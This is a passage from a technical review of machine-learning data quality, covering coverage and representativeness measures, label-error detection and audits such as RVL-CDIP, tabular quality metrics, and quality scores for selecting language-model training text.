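Experimental results were close to this prediction. With ten classes and ten examples to pick, two common methods that score each example separately covered 6.0 and 6.7 classes on average, while a method that considered the examples already chosen covered 9.7. Classifiers trained without any examples of a class were right on only 0–5% of the test examples from that class.

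Across Bai and Zhi's main experiments, datasets with better coverage generally produced more accurate models. In one experiment, the team knew only the broad category of each image, such as a type of animal, while the model had to learn the narrower classes within it. The model reached 41.9% accuracy when the team chose images to cover the variety within each category, compared with 24.0% when it chose the most typical images, balanced across categories.

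These results apply mainly to small selections from a collection with many near-duplicates. As the selection grows, almost any selection method includes examples from every group, so coverage no longer separates good datasets from bad ones. This may already be true for a carmaker with thousands of images of every listed condition.

Coverage also depends on a model, because Bai and Zhi's groups are those that the model's internal features distinguish. The measure failed on Waterbirds, a set of bird photos in which the background usually matches the type of bird. The model's features did not separate the unusual cases, such as a water bird on land, so coverage calculated from those features could not ensure that the dataset included them. Coverage also failed when the quality of examples varied independently of it, because a corrupted image can increase measured coverage without helping the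 model.

### When frequency matters

Datasets that contain every combination of features can still differ in how often each combination appears. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025), from Virginia Tech and NIST, measured this unevenness in training sets and its effect on the trained models in a pilot study with one public dataset and several older machine-learning methods.

Greater imbalance in the data sometimes improved performance and sometimes reduced it. Standard estimates of feature importance did not predict the effect of the imbalance, and adding more data did not always remove that effect. If imbalance can either help or hurt, a team cannot use an evenness score to rank datasets unless it also knows which imbalances help. The study is only a pilot, but several of its researchers had helped develop the coverage measures, so they had no obvious reason to look for a negative result.

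Large differences between training data and the data in use are easier to interpret. In *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance*, Karr and Ruane (2026) degraded training data in several ways and used it to train four kinds of classifier to classify fragments of DNA. All four eventually went from mostly correct to correct only by coincidence.

As the training data moved farther from the data under analysis, the classifiers also agreed with one another more, because they were wrong in the same way. A team therefore cannot use agreement among several models as a substitute for checking representativeness.

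### What MLEAP tested

Aviation engineers need measures that work on their own data as well as on handwritten digits. EASA commissioned a two-year project, MLEAP, to look for them. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) describes the work by the consortium of Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis on representativeness and on completeness, which is close to what this field calls coverage.

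The consortium identified more than 15 factors that influence these two properties. The factors come from the system's technical requirements, the development process, and other aspects of data quality. The consortium then reviewed more than 80 references and selected methods to test. The engineers tried these methods on small practice datasets, then on larger ones they knew well, and finally on data from three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' instructions, detecting dents and lightning damage on aircraft, and helping drones avoid collisions.

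The methods produced useful information about images and tables of numbers, but not about speech. The engineers had hoped to measure each of the 15 factors separately, but none of the methods could isolate even a few of them. Most of the available tools had other purposes and did not measure completeness or representativeness directly.

Suppose that, during an acceptance check, a tool reports that photos of dents on aircraft are unusually similar. The photographer may have used the same hangar lights every time, the dents may really look alike, or the labellers may have missed the smaller ones. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, but a single score does not distinguish between them. The consortium still considered most of the methods helpful, provided experts interpreted the results and used several methods together.

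It concluded that a team needs both the operational design domain and a trained model to assess its data. The operational design domain gives the team a list of conditions to cover before training. The model's errors then show which conditions need more data and whether the list left any out. In the RarePlanes experiment, for example, a list could have included both time of day and viewing angle, but engineers had to train detectors to learn that only time of day had a clear effect.

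Collision avoidance should be one of the easier cases for specifying data, because the network is trained to reproduce existing lookup tables, so the correct output for every entry is already known. Still, two approaches to reducing the effects of unbalanced data did not clearly improve the network's performance on new cases, although the consortium thought they might make it more stable.

### How much data each group needs

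Even a perfectly representative dataset does not necessarily give the lowest error. In *Representation Matters*, a paper from 2021, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues modelled how error depends on the way a team divides its training data between groups. Let *n*_g be the number of examples from group *g* and *n* the total. Their formula for the group's error is roughly

σ_g² *n*_g^(−*p*) + τ_g² *n*^(−*q*) + δ_g

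The first term shrinks as the team adds examples from the group. The second shrinks as the team adds examples from any group, because the model can learn things from adults that also help it detect children. The last term is the error that more data of the same kind won't remove.

If the first term has the same *p* for every group and the second is small enough to ignore, average error across the population is lowest when each group's share of the training data is proportional to (γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(*p*+1)), where γ_g is group *g*'s share of the population. The exponent is less than one, so a small group should usually have a larger share of the training data than of the population.

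Children make up 12.5% of the pedestrians in SMIRK's dataset. With that share and an illustrative value of *p* = 0.5, the training set that minimizes average error would be about 21% children if children and adults are equally hard to learn, and 30% if σ² is twice as large for children. A check that required the training data to match the population would reject both training sets.

Equal numbers would not produce equal error rates either. If σ² is twice as large for children as for adults and the other terms are ignored, a dataset split evenly between them would leave the error rate for children twice as high. To make the rates equal, the team would need four times as many children as adults, which might make the detector worse for adults. Even that ratio would not equalize the rates if the error that remains with unlimited data is higher for children.

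In 2021, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues reported that training face recognition models only on African faces led to less racial bias than training them on a racially balanced set. An engineer who used balance as an acceptance criterion would have preferred the dataset that produced more bias.

Frequency has also helped predict performance in much larger datasets. In 2024, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues counted how often thousands of concepts, such as particular animals and objects, appeared in the pretraining data of models that connect images with text. They compared the counts with the models' zero-shot accuracy (accuracy on a task without further training for it). Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold increase in examples added a similar number of percentage points. *How Dataset Diversity Impacts AI Model Performance*, a part of the paper republished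 by HackerNoon, calls concept frequency a key indicator of performance and describes control experiments to check the result.

This is stronger evidence for counting examples than the experiments with digits, because it covers many concepts and several pretraining datasets. A developer could search a corpus for rare concepts and expect the model to be weaker on them. But a logarithmic curve has no point at which a concept becomes adequately covered. Going from 100 examples to 1,000 adds about as much accuracy as going from 100,000 to a million. The acceptable number depends on how much accuracy the use requires, so the team still has to measure *e(n)*, the error after training on *n* examples.

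### A threshold in the wrong unit

No coverage threshold guaranteed good performance in the digits experiment. At 90°, the network got 79% of the covered images wrong, even though every pair of values in those images was in the training data. A threshold on the amount of data can fail more simply if the developer can meet it without adding much information.

*KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes an attempt to build a program that judges how urgently patients need care from messages in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. The specification required at least a million unique examples. A script generated them in 130 seconds by adding greetings, times and closing lines to a small stock of phrases. One phrase about a fever and a rash had 446 variants, each a unique row, but all with the same symptoms and the same label.

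The first version of the corpus had a million rows in four languages, built from 184 phrases. A Kinyarwanda speaker later read it and found the sentences grammatical but unlike anything a patient would say. Bayizere rebuilt the corpus in Kinyarwanda alone, with 330,000 rows, 2,000 for each of 165 phrases.

The specification also contained nine quality checks, and the generated corpus failed at least four. One check required 3,000 separately written phrases per language, but the project had 165. Another allowed at most 50 rows per phrase, so a million rows would require 20,000 phrases. Bayizere estimates that clinicians would need 660 to 990 hours to write the missing 19,835, assuming two or three minutes each.

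The row count was also misleading for the project's other languages. English, French and Swahili each had about 2,300 written sentences, the part that takes people the most time to produce, but no rows, because nobody had written the greetings and closing lines that the generator needed.

Counting rows can make a test look stronger than it is. One evaluation set had 17,942 rows but only nine distinct sentences. By the 3/*p* rule, a model that made no errors on 17,942 independent examples would have an error rate below about one in 6,000, with 95% confidence. With nine independent examples, the bound is only 28%, since 0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05. Bayizere's evaluation program counts sentences, so it returned no verdict.

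A model trained on one of these uniform corpora changed its judgement of urgency for 31.5% of inputs when the capitalisation changed, and for 21.0% after a single typing error. Bayizere does not claim that the lack of variety caused this. A proper test of that cause would compare the model with one trained on more varied text.

*KinyaMed* is a single-author project, and no clinician has checked its labels. It shows that a million rows can contain very little information. Counting separately written phrases is a better criterion because a program cannot inflate that count so easily, but the minimum of 3,000 is also untested. No Kinyarwanda corpus in the project has met it, so nobody knows whether a model trained on a corpus that did would classify urgency reliably.

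## Whether label quality predicts failures

A dataset can cover every condition in the right proportions and still have wrong labels. For example, a more varied version of *KinyaMed* could still teach a model the wrong response to a fever with a rash if its urgency labels were wrong. Wrong labels can make a model fail, but the share of wrong labels is a poor guide to how badly it will fail. It matters more whether the errors follow a pattern and whether the test data contains the same errors.

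### Measuring label quality

The simplest check is to have two people label the same examples independently. Raw agreement can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other, so researchers often use a statistic called kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of examples on which the annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each annotator marks 10% of images as containing a pedestrian. They would then agree by chance on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of images. If they actually agree on 95%, κ is 0.13/0.18 ≈ 0.72.

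Kappa measures whether annotators agree, not whether their labels are correct. If the instructions wrongly tell everyone to label people pushing bicycles as cyclists, the annotators can agree perfectly and all be wrong. Calculating kappa also requires several labels for each example. *Metric Hub* (Becker, Oppelt and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 60 data quality metrics for medical AI, includes correlation between annotators as a measure of noisy labels, but warns that a dataset may not have labels from more than one person.

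A team can instead have experts relabel a random sample and count how often the original labels differ. This estimates the error rate directly, but expert time is expensive. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a way to choose which labels to check, using a model trained on the labels themselves. The method has five steps:

1. Train a classifier on part of the data and apply it to the rest. Repeat with different parts until every example has predictions from a model that did not train on it.
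2. For each class, take the examples with that label and average the probability that the model gives to the class. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Treat an example as a likely member of any class whose threshold it reaches. If it reaches several, choose the class with the highest probability.
4. Flag the example if its likely class differs from its label.
5. Scale the counts to the number of examples with each label, and use them to estimate the share of wrong labels.

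Here is how this works for ten images, five labelled "pedestrian" and five "cyclist":

| Label | Model's probability for that label, image by image | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85, 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Cyclist | 0.70, 0.70, 0.65, 0.65, 0.30 | 0.60 |

The last "pedestrian" image has a cyclist probability of 0.85, which is above the threshold of 0.60, so the method flags it. The model's prediction also differs from the label for the last "cyclist" image, but the pedestrian probability of 0.70 is below the threshold of 0.75, so the method does not flag it. The estimated error rate is one in ten.

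Confident learning assumes that the chance of a labeling mistake depends only on an example's true class, and that correct labels dominate, so that a pedestrian is more likely than a cyclist to be labeled "pedestrian". In practice, it works only when errors are exceptions to what the model has learned. People pushing bicycles, for example, break the first assumption if annotators consistently label them as cyclists. A model trained on those labels will confidently predict "cyclist" for them, so the method will flag none of the mistakes. If one annotator labels such a person correctly, the method may flag that correct label instead.

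### Errors in well-known test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to look for label errors in ten popular test sets of images, text and audio. They showed flagged examples to five crowdworkers each, and counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers supported it. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photos, they confirmed only 54 of 275. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also reports that the errors people recognise in CIFAR-10 differ from those that confident learning finds.

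Northcutt and colleagues estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the datasets, ranging from 0.15% for the handwritten digits in MNIST to 10% for the sketches in QuickDraw. The estimate for ImageNet, a large collection of photos, was 6%. Experts then reviewed 1,934 ImageNet photos, about half of which the team's method had not flagged as possible errors. They judged 16% of the unflagged photos to be mislabelled, which raised the estimate for ImageNet to nearly 20%.

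In more than half of the errors in the unflagged photos, both the given label and another one were correct. If only labels with a single better alternative count as errors, the experts' figures imply an error rate of roughly 5%. ImageNet could therefore pass or fail a 10% limit depending on who checks the labels and what they count as an error.

Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting ImageNet's test labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 models, but nearly reversed their ranking on the mislabelled photos that had a clear correct label. On those photos, NASNet, a large model, fell from first place to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The larger models had reproduced more of the original mistakes. ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 overall if the share of such mislabelled photos in the test set rose from about 3% to 9%. The researchers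 did not establish whether the larger models had learned the mistakes from their training labels or developers had tuned them to the faulty test labels.

### Training errors and test errors

Errors in test labels mislead engineers about how well a model works, without changing the model itself. At MNIST's label error rate, the lowest of the ten datasets, 45 labels would be wrong in the 30,000-image test for a model error rate below one in 10,000, so a perfect model would appear to fail 45 times. Engineers could recheck those 45 images by hand. But if a model's answer matches a wrong label, the test counts the answer as correct, and nobody has a reason to recheck the image.

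Errors in training labels change the model, and how much depends on their pattern. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 training labels are wrong. If the errors are random, about 90% of the labels are still correct in every condition, and a model with enough data can learn the right answers. But if all 1,000 errors are labels of "cyclist" on people pushing bicycles, a model that learns its labels perfectly will be wrong about every such person.

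The test data may contain the same kind of errors, for example because the same annotators labelled it. The table shows what would happen in an ideal case, in which the model learns the most common label for each condition:

| Pattern of errors | Wrong labels | Model's true error rate | Accuracy measured on the test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| All people pushing bicycles | 10% | 10% | 100% |

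The two datasets have the same label error rate, but the model trained on the more dangerous one gets the perfect test score. That dataset may also have the higher kappa because, unlike random mistakes, shared mistakes don't reduce agreement between annotators.

### When nobody defined the categories

An audit published in October 2026 found this problem in a real dataset. RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 scanned pages, which became public through lawsuits against US tobacco companies. Each page belongs to one of 16 categories, such as letter, memo or invoice. Researchers use it as the standard test of document classification, and the best reported accuracy is 98.8%. The dataset's creators never published definitions of the categories.

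Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, wrote the missing definitions, and seven student volunteers spent about two years checking every page against them. Kappa was 0.74 on a sample of 1,500 pages. The volunteers found that 10.5% of the labels were wrong. About half of the mislabelled pages fitted none of the categories, and most of the rest belonged in a different one. The error rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31% for letters. Many of the errors also ran in one direction, with 3,253 memos labelled as letters but only 92 letters labelled as memos.

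Whether some labels count as errors depends on rules the auditors had to choose. For example, bank cheques appeared under both "budget" and "invoice", and Larson and Leach assigned them to "budget" because they were more common there. Under the opposite rule, the cheques labelled "budget" would have been the errors.

Confident learning missed most of the wrong labels when Larson and Leach applied it to the 40,000 test pages, using predictions from 11 models. The reviewers had found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8% of these pages, but the method estimated only 2.0–6.0%, depending on the model, and flagged only 10.5–22.8% of the bad labels. The most accurate model, LayoutLMv3, found the fewest. Nobody had specified the boundary between categories such as letters and memos, so the same mistakes recurred throughout the dataset and the models learned them. A team with a 7% limit on label errors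 would have accepted the test set based on the estimate from any of the 11 models.

The original test also counted predictions as correct when they repeated the labelling mistakes. The reviewers had found a correct category for 1,166 of the mislabelled test pages, and LayoutLMv3 predicted the original, wrong category for 76% of them. When Larson and Leach corrected only the test labels, a simple classifier using word counts and image features rose from fifth place to second, narrowly passing LayoutLMv3.

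They then retrained the models on corrected labels, leaving out the 7% of training pages that had no single clear category. They tested the models on the corrected test pages and on 1,002 pages from other sources.

| Model | Gain on RVL-CDIP test pages | Gain on pages from other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Seven image models | 3 to 4 points | 10.0 to 15.7 points |
| LayoutLMv3, which uses text, layout and image | 2.7 points | 13.4 points |
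| Classifier using only word counts | 4.5 points | 1.1 points |

This is strong evidence that bad labels cause failures. Becker and colleagues object to judging data by model performance because a model's design and training also affect its score, but Larson and Leach kept design and training fixed and changed only the data. The usual test set greatly understated the harm to the image models.

However, the label error rate did not predict how much harm the bad labels would do or which kinds of page they would affect most. The same labels lowered one model's score on outside pages by about 1 point and another's by almost 16. Nearly all of LayoutLMv3's gain on outside pages after the labels were corrected came from handwritten pages, where its accuracy rose from 16–31% to 93%. The label error rate for handwritten pages was 12.7%, close to the dataset average, while letters had the highest rate.

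### Metrics for tables

Quality metrics for tables of records also vary in which errors they detect. ISO's standards define many such metrics but often don't specify how to calculate them. In *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics*, Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026) implemented 20 of them in software. They tested most of these on a table of hospital data by introducing one kind of error at a time into as many as half of the values in each affected column.

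The closest equivalent to a wrong label was a swap, which replaces a value with another from the same column. One metric checks whether each value also appears in clean reference data. Typing errors lowered its score by 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, but swaps lowered it by less than 0.01. Label completeness, the share of records that have a label, did not change, so a dataset could get a perfect completeness score with every label wrong. A metric based on relationships between columns fell by 0.89 after swaps, and one that used a language model to judge each value in context fell by 0.57.

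Jung and colleagues also tested whether the scores declined along with a model's performance. They used 745,380 synthetic patient records and a classifier that predicts which patients have had a fall. They damaged the records by deleting medical and nursing data, entering wrong risk levels, shifting ages by a century and adding typing errors to diagnosis codes. They measured performance by the probability that the classifier ranks a random patient who fell above one who did not. This probability dropped from 0.879 with clean data to 0.856 with 10% of the cells in the affected columns damaged, and 0.776 with 50% damaged.

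At 50% damage, the metric for values outside their valid range fell from 1 to 0.5, while the metric for agreement with reference data fell only to 0.975. A limit of 0.9 would therefore allow very different amounts of damage depending on the metric. Some scores did not change at all. The share of complete records, for example, stayed at zero because every record had a missing value before the damage.

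This experiment supports using the metrics to monitor the data a finished model receives. It does not show that the metrics can qualify training data, because Jung and colleagues trained the classifier on clean records and damaged only the test records. They also left the labels intact, so the experiment did not test the effect of wrong labels.

### Several defects at once

Real datasets usually have several defects, which makes it harder to set a limit for each one separately. Dapaah and Grabowski (2025), in *When Data Quality Issues Collide*, studied 374 datasets used to predict which parts of a program contain bugs. They measured five defects in each dataset, not including label errors. They then trained five standard classifiers on each dataset and modelled how the defects related to accuracy. Even the least common defect appeared alongside others in more than 93% of the datasets.

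For three of the defects, they report a tipping point beyond which accuracy suffers in most of the classifiers:

| Defect | Tipping point | Average score across the datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between classes | 0.18–0.20 | 0.21 |
| Imbalance between classes | 0.65–0.70 | 0.68 |
| Irrelevant features | about 0.94 | 0.96 |

An imbalance of 0.65–0.70 means roughly six examples of one class for each of the other. The three tipping points may not be suitable as acceptance limits, because the model of accuracy expresses each defect's effect relative to an average. Even a steadily falling curve would therefore cross from positive to negative near the middle of the data, and all three tipping points are close to the average score. A limit of 0.94 on irrelevant features would also reject at least three-quarters of the datasets.

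The effect of a defect can also depend on other defects and on the classifier. For decision trees, outliers were associated with slightly better accuracy when a dataset had relatively few irrelevant features, so a strict limit on outliers could remove useful data. Noise in the features was the most influential defect for one classifier and among the least influential for another. Dapaah and Grabowski used default settings, and the associations they found do not prove that the defects caused the differences in accuracy.

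The RVL-CDIP audit provides more direct evidence that near-duplicates and wrong labels interact. About 35% of the test pages had a near-duplicate in the training data, which made the test easier. Removing these pages lowered the retrained models' accuracy by 1.8 to 4.2 points under the original labels, but by only 0.9 to 3.1 points after the labels were corrected. Part of the original drop came from wrong labels, which were more common among the remaining pages. Measuring the effect of each defect separately and adding the results would therefore give the wrong total.

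### A label criterion that could be defended

None of these studies shows that a label-error threshold found on one task works on another. The audit gives reason to doubt that a single threshold could work across tasks, since the same errors affected models very differently even on one task.

A defensible criterion would start with written definitions that settle the difficult cases, such as people pushing bicycles. Two or more annotators would label a sample independently, and low agreement would show that the definitions need work. Experts would then check a random sample from each important condition. By the 3/*p* rule, if experts find no errors in 300 labels for children, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the dataset's labels for children are wrong.

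The team should also record which labels annotators confuse, because a repeated confusion is more dangerous than the same number of random errors. A sample may give a close estimate of the error rate but miss some of these patterns. In an earlier study, Larson and colleagues checked 16,000 RVL-CDIP pages and estimated an error rate of 8.1%, not counting pages that fitted several categories. In the full review, the comparable figure was 9.0%. Press releases appeared under both "news article" and "presentation", a problem that was found only in the full review.

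To set the limit, the team could measure a curve like *e(n)*, varying the rate of these confusions in carefully checked training data instead of the number of examples. The limit would be the highest rate at which the model still meets its safety requirement. It would apply only to that task, kind of network and pattern of errors.

Test labels need a stricter limit than training labels, because the team uses them to judge everything else. Northcutt and colleagues recommend prioritising test labels when a team cannot afford to check both. For a safety-critical condition with a few hundred test images, experts could check every label, including those on which the model and the original annotator agree. This approach suits detectors and small fine-tuning sets, but not the unlabelled text used in pretraining, for which developers rely on quality scores.

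## Whether quality scores for text predict what a language model gains

A language model learns from pretraining text by predicting the text itself, so there are no separate labels for experts to check. Developers instead score each document or dataset for quality and discard whatever falls below a cutoff. These scores help remove the worst web text, and one predicts benchmark results well in several subjects. But none has worked in every subject, and researchers have rarely tested whether any predicts harmful behaviour.

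### What the scores measure

*DataPrep-Bench* (Liang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 scores for training text. Most of them measure perplexity, educational value, a language model's preferences, diversity, or distance from a target.

Perplexity measures how poorly a reference language model predicts a text. If the model gives the actual next token a probability of 1/50 each time, the perplexity is 50. Garbled text has a high perplexity, but so does a good paper on a subject that barely appears in the reference model's training data. A cookie notice repeated on thousands of websites has a low perplexity.

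An educational-value classifier estimates how useful a page would be for teaching. To build FineWeb-Edu, a widely used dataset filtered with such a classifier, developers had a large language model rate web pages from 0 to 5 against written criteria. They then trained a much smaller model to copy the ratings, because running the large one on the whole web would take too much compute. A typical filter keeps pages that score at least 3.

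In QuRating, a strong language model compares pairs of texts on writing style, required expertise, facts or educational value, and a scoring model learns to predict its choices.

Diversity measures describe how varied a text or dataset is. The simplest ones count the different words or phrases, which would probably have exposed the repetition in *KinyaMed*. Others use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model calculates so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

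A distance score compares a dataset with a sample of the target, such as worked mathematics problems for a model that will do mathematics. Liang and colleagues use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the similarity of texts within each dataset with their similarity across the two. Let *x* and *x′* be random texts from the candidate dataset, and *y* and *y′* random texts from the target sample. Let κ be the similarity of two texts' embeddings, on a scale from 0 to 1, and E the average over many random draws. Then:

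MMD² = E[κ(*x*, *x′*)] + E[κ(*y*, *y′*)] − 2E[κ(*x*, *y*)]

If the average similarity is 0.7 within each dataset and 0.7 between them, the MMD is zero. If the similarity between them is 0.2 instead, MMD² = 0.7 + 0.7 − 2 × 0.2 = 1. Liang and colleagues calculate this distance from 5,000 random examples per dataset and reverse its sign, so that a higher score means a closer match.

### Eighteen scores in six subjects

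Liang and colleagues gathered between 8 and 14 public fine-tuning datasets for each of six subjects. They scored every dataset, fine-tuned three base models (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, with 7 or 8 billion parameters) on each one, and tested the fine-tuned models in that dataset's subject. If a score predicts what a model gains, datasets with higher scores should produce models with better test results.

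The table gives the absolute values of three scores' average correlations across the base models. The distance score's correlations were positive in the first four subjects. The third column shows how large a single model's correlation must be to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Subject | Datasets | Needed for significance | Distance score | QuRating, educational value | Superfiltering |
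|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General text | 14 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Mathematics | 10 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Science | 9 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Medicine | 8 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Finance | 8 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Law | 8 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The distance score was the only one of the 18 with an average correlation above 0.70 in mathematics, science and medicine. In mathematics, its correlation was 0.93 for Llama and 0.94 for Mistral. QuRating's educational-value rating was nearly useless in most subjects. FineWeb-Edu's average correlation never exceeded 0.60 in either direction and was only 0.13 in finance. However, it was designed to filter web pages, so ranking question-and-answer sets is an unusually hard test for it.

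The correlation between some scores and the model's gains changed sign between subjects or models, so selecting by those scores would sometimes have picked the worse dataset. A team can't use a score as an acceptance criterion unless it knows in advance whether a higher score means a larger or smaller gain.

Almost every score did poorly in finance and law. Liang and colleagues report that Superfiltering, which uses the difference between a weak and a strong model's prediction errors, led in finance with an average correlation of 0.67, although they also write that no score had a strong average correlation in either subject. They suggest that general-purpose embeddings may not capture the professional conventions that the finance and law tests examine. They also point out that only one of the eight datasets in each pool came from the subject being tested. This mix can't be the whole explanation,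 because the medical pool had the same mix and the distance score did well there.

The mix also makes the medical result less impressive. One of the eight datasets is medical, so a score can get a high correlation largely by separating that dataset from the other seven, which an engineer could do by reading the titles. A harder test would compare many medical datasets of varying quality.

The distance score also uses a sample of the target domain, which most of the other scores lacked. Liang and colleagues developed both the score and the benchmark, and they left out gradient-based methods that also use the target task, partly because these take too much compute. Testing 18 scores in six subjects with three models also gives 324 correlations, and about 16 of them would appear significant by chance even if no score had any value. The distance score's results in mathematics are too strong to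 attribute to chance, but another score's single success in one subject could easily be luck.

Evidence from pretraining also favours comparing data with its target. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) measures how closely the word frequencies in a corpus match those in a benchmark. For a model with 3.36 billion parameters, this measure ranked three corpora correctly on all eight benchmarks, including those on which C4, the older web corpus, beat two newer corpora with better reputations. But a certifier who scored data against a published benchmark would encourage developers to imitate that benchmark. Liang and colleagues avoid this by using a separate dataset as the target sample.

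Selecting individual examples is harder still. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) reports that many published methods did worse than random choice at picking large fine-tuning sets from large pools. A method based on a model's internal representations of the examples did better than random choice.

### The same data can help one model and hurt another

In a second experiment, Liang and colleagues used 12 automated methods to turn the same source texts, mostly textbooks, into questions and answers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 on a general set of instructions, with and without each method's output. In finance, all 12 outputs improved Llama's average result, but 10 made Qwen's worse. Qwen started at 57.8 and Llama at 15.1, so Llama probably had more to learn from basic material.

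A score calculated only from a dataset's files is the same for every model, so it can't predict that the dataset will help Llama and hurt Qwen.

In mathematics, science and general text, all 12 outputs made Llama worse. Liang and colleagues argue that ordinary quality scores for this text would have been high and would not have revealed the harm. That is plausible, but they do not report scoring these datasets.

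*OpenDataArena* (2025), which covers about 120 fine-tuning datasets, measures more directly how well a ranking transfers between models. It compares dataset rankings for Qwen2.5 with those for its successor, Qwen3. The correlation was 0.90 in mathematics, 0.35 in science, 0.28 in programming and −0.32 in general text. The paper suggests that Qwen3 had already learned most of what the general datasets teach. The comparison included only the better-performing datasets in each subject, which probably lowered the correlations because those datasets differ less. Even so, a quality certificate for a general fine-tuning set could be out of date as soon as developers switch to a new base model.

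The same researchers found that the correlation between a score and performance depends on the subject. Average answer length had a correlation of 0.81 with performance in mathematics, where long answers often show each step of the reasoning. In programming, the correlation was −0.29. Ratings of how clearly the questions were written had a correlation of −0.51 with performance in mathematics, so an acceptance criterion that required clear questions would have tended to reject the better mathematics datasets.

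### What a quality classifier keeps

Pretraining developers often filter web text with a classifier that compares it with a small collection of good writing. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, examine how this method works:

1. Developers choose a reference set that they consider high quality.
2. They convert the reference documents and a sample of web pages into embeddings.
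3. They train a classifier to tell the two groups apart.
4. They score every web page by how likely the classifier considers it to be a reference document, and keep the highest-scoring share.

Many developers assume that this selects the web pages most like the reference set. But an ideal classifier gives a page *x* the score

*s*(*x*) = *p*_ref(*x*) / (*p*_ref(*x*) + *p*_web(*x*))

where *p*_ref and *p*_web measure how common such a page is in the reference set and on the web. Suppose encyclopedia-style pages make up 10% of the reference set and 10% of the web, while worked exercises make up 2% of the reference set and 0.2% of the web. The encyclopedia-style pages score 0.5 and the exercises 0.91. The filter prefers the exercises, even though the reference set contains five times as many encyclopedia-style pages, because exercises are so rare on the web.

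Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on web text filtered at different levels of strictness. For most reference sets, stricter filtering improved the models' results on ARC Easy, a test of school science questions. But with two of the reference sets, models trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted the reference text less accurately than a model trained on unfiltered web text. The filter had improved the test results without making the training data more like the reference set.

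In another experiment, they used a classifier to build a reference set large enough to train on directly. A model trained on this set scored 50.1% on the test. They then used the set as the reference for a second classifier, and a model trained on the top 1% of web pages by that classifier's ranking scored 53.8%. This shows that more text from the reference set is not always the best training data. It doesn't show that filtered web pages are better than carefully written books, because the reference set was also filtered web text.

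*From Data to Device* (2026) supports the conclusion that the main value of filtering is in removing bad text. It tested German models of 2.7 billion parameters, each trained on 20 billion tokens. The model trained on text that the document filters had rejected did worst, and favouring text with higher educational scores improved performance.

Scores are less reliable for ranking acceptable pages. Nait Saada and colleagues propose that if one dataset is cleaner than another, a model trained on the cleaner one should predict even the dirtier text better than a model trained on the dirtier text. This is possible because training is imperfect and clean text can be easier to learn from. Datasets with different shares of shuffled documents mostly behaved this way, but datasets grouped by classifier score did not. A model trained on pages with average scores predicted the top-scoring 5% better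 than a model trained on that 5%, possibly because the average pages were more varied.

The classifier can also learn a feature unrelated to quality. Documents in OpenOrca, one of the reference sets, are shorter than most web pages, so the classifier gave short pages higher scores. This bias disappeared only when the researchers trained the classifier against short web pages.

No reference set was best for every test. The best share of pages to keep also changed with the amount of training compute, without a clear pattern. These experiments, which used models with at most 1.3 billion parameters, do not support a fixed cutoff for every corpus.

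### Passing on style

A page can also get a higher score without any new information. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. They scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu and two similar classifiers made by Nvidia.

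| Classifier | Average rise after rewriting | Original average | Rewritten average |
|---|---|---|---|
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 0.43 | 1.17 | 1.60 |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 0.41 | 1.18 | 1.59 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.30 | 1.19 | 1.49 |

With a cutoff of 3, the classifiers accepted between 5% and just over 7% of the pages in rewritten form after scoring the originals 2 or less. With a cutoff of 4, FineWeb-Edu still accepted about 1%. In a separate test of FineWeb-Edu, rewriting raised the average score in all 26 subject areas.

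Part of the problem comes from the ratings used to train the classifiers. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked three students to rate each of 100 pages by the same written criteria as the language model. The students' scores were on average 0.77 points lower than the model's. The researchers had chosen pages whose scores rose most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages.

Some of the rewritten pages may have deserved to pass. Other researchers have used similar rewriting to improve training data, and a clearer page could be easier for a model to learn from. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did not train models on the two versions, so they show that style can change the decision but not that the change makes the model worse. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports classifiers that worked across languages, but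 similarly leaves open whether they had learned something general about quality or only shared formatting, such as Wikipedia's.

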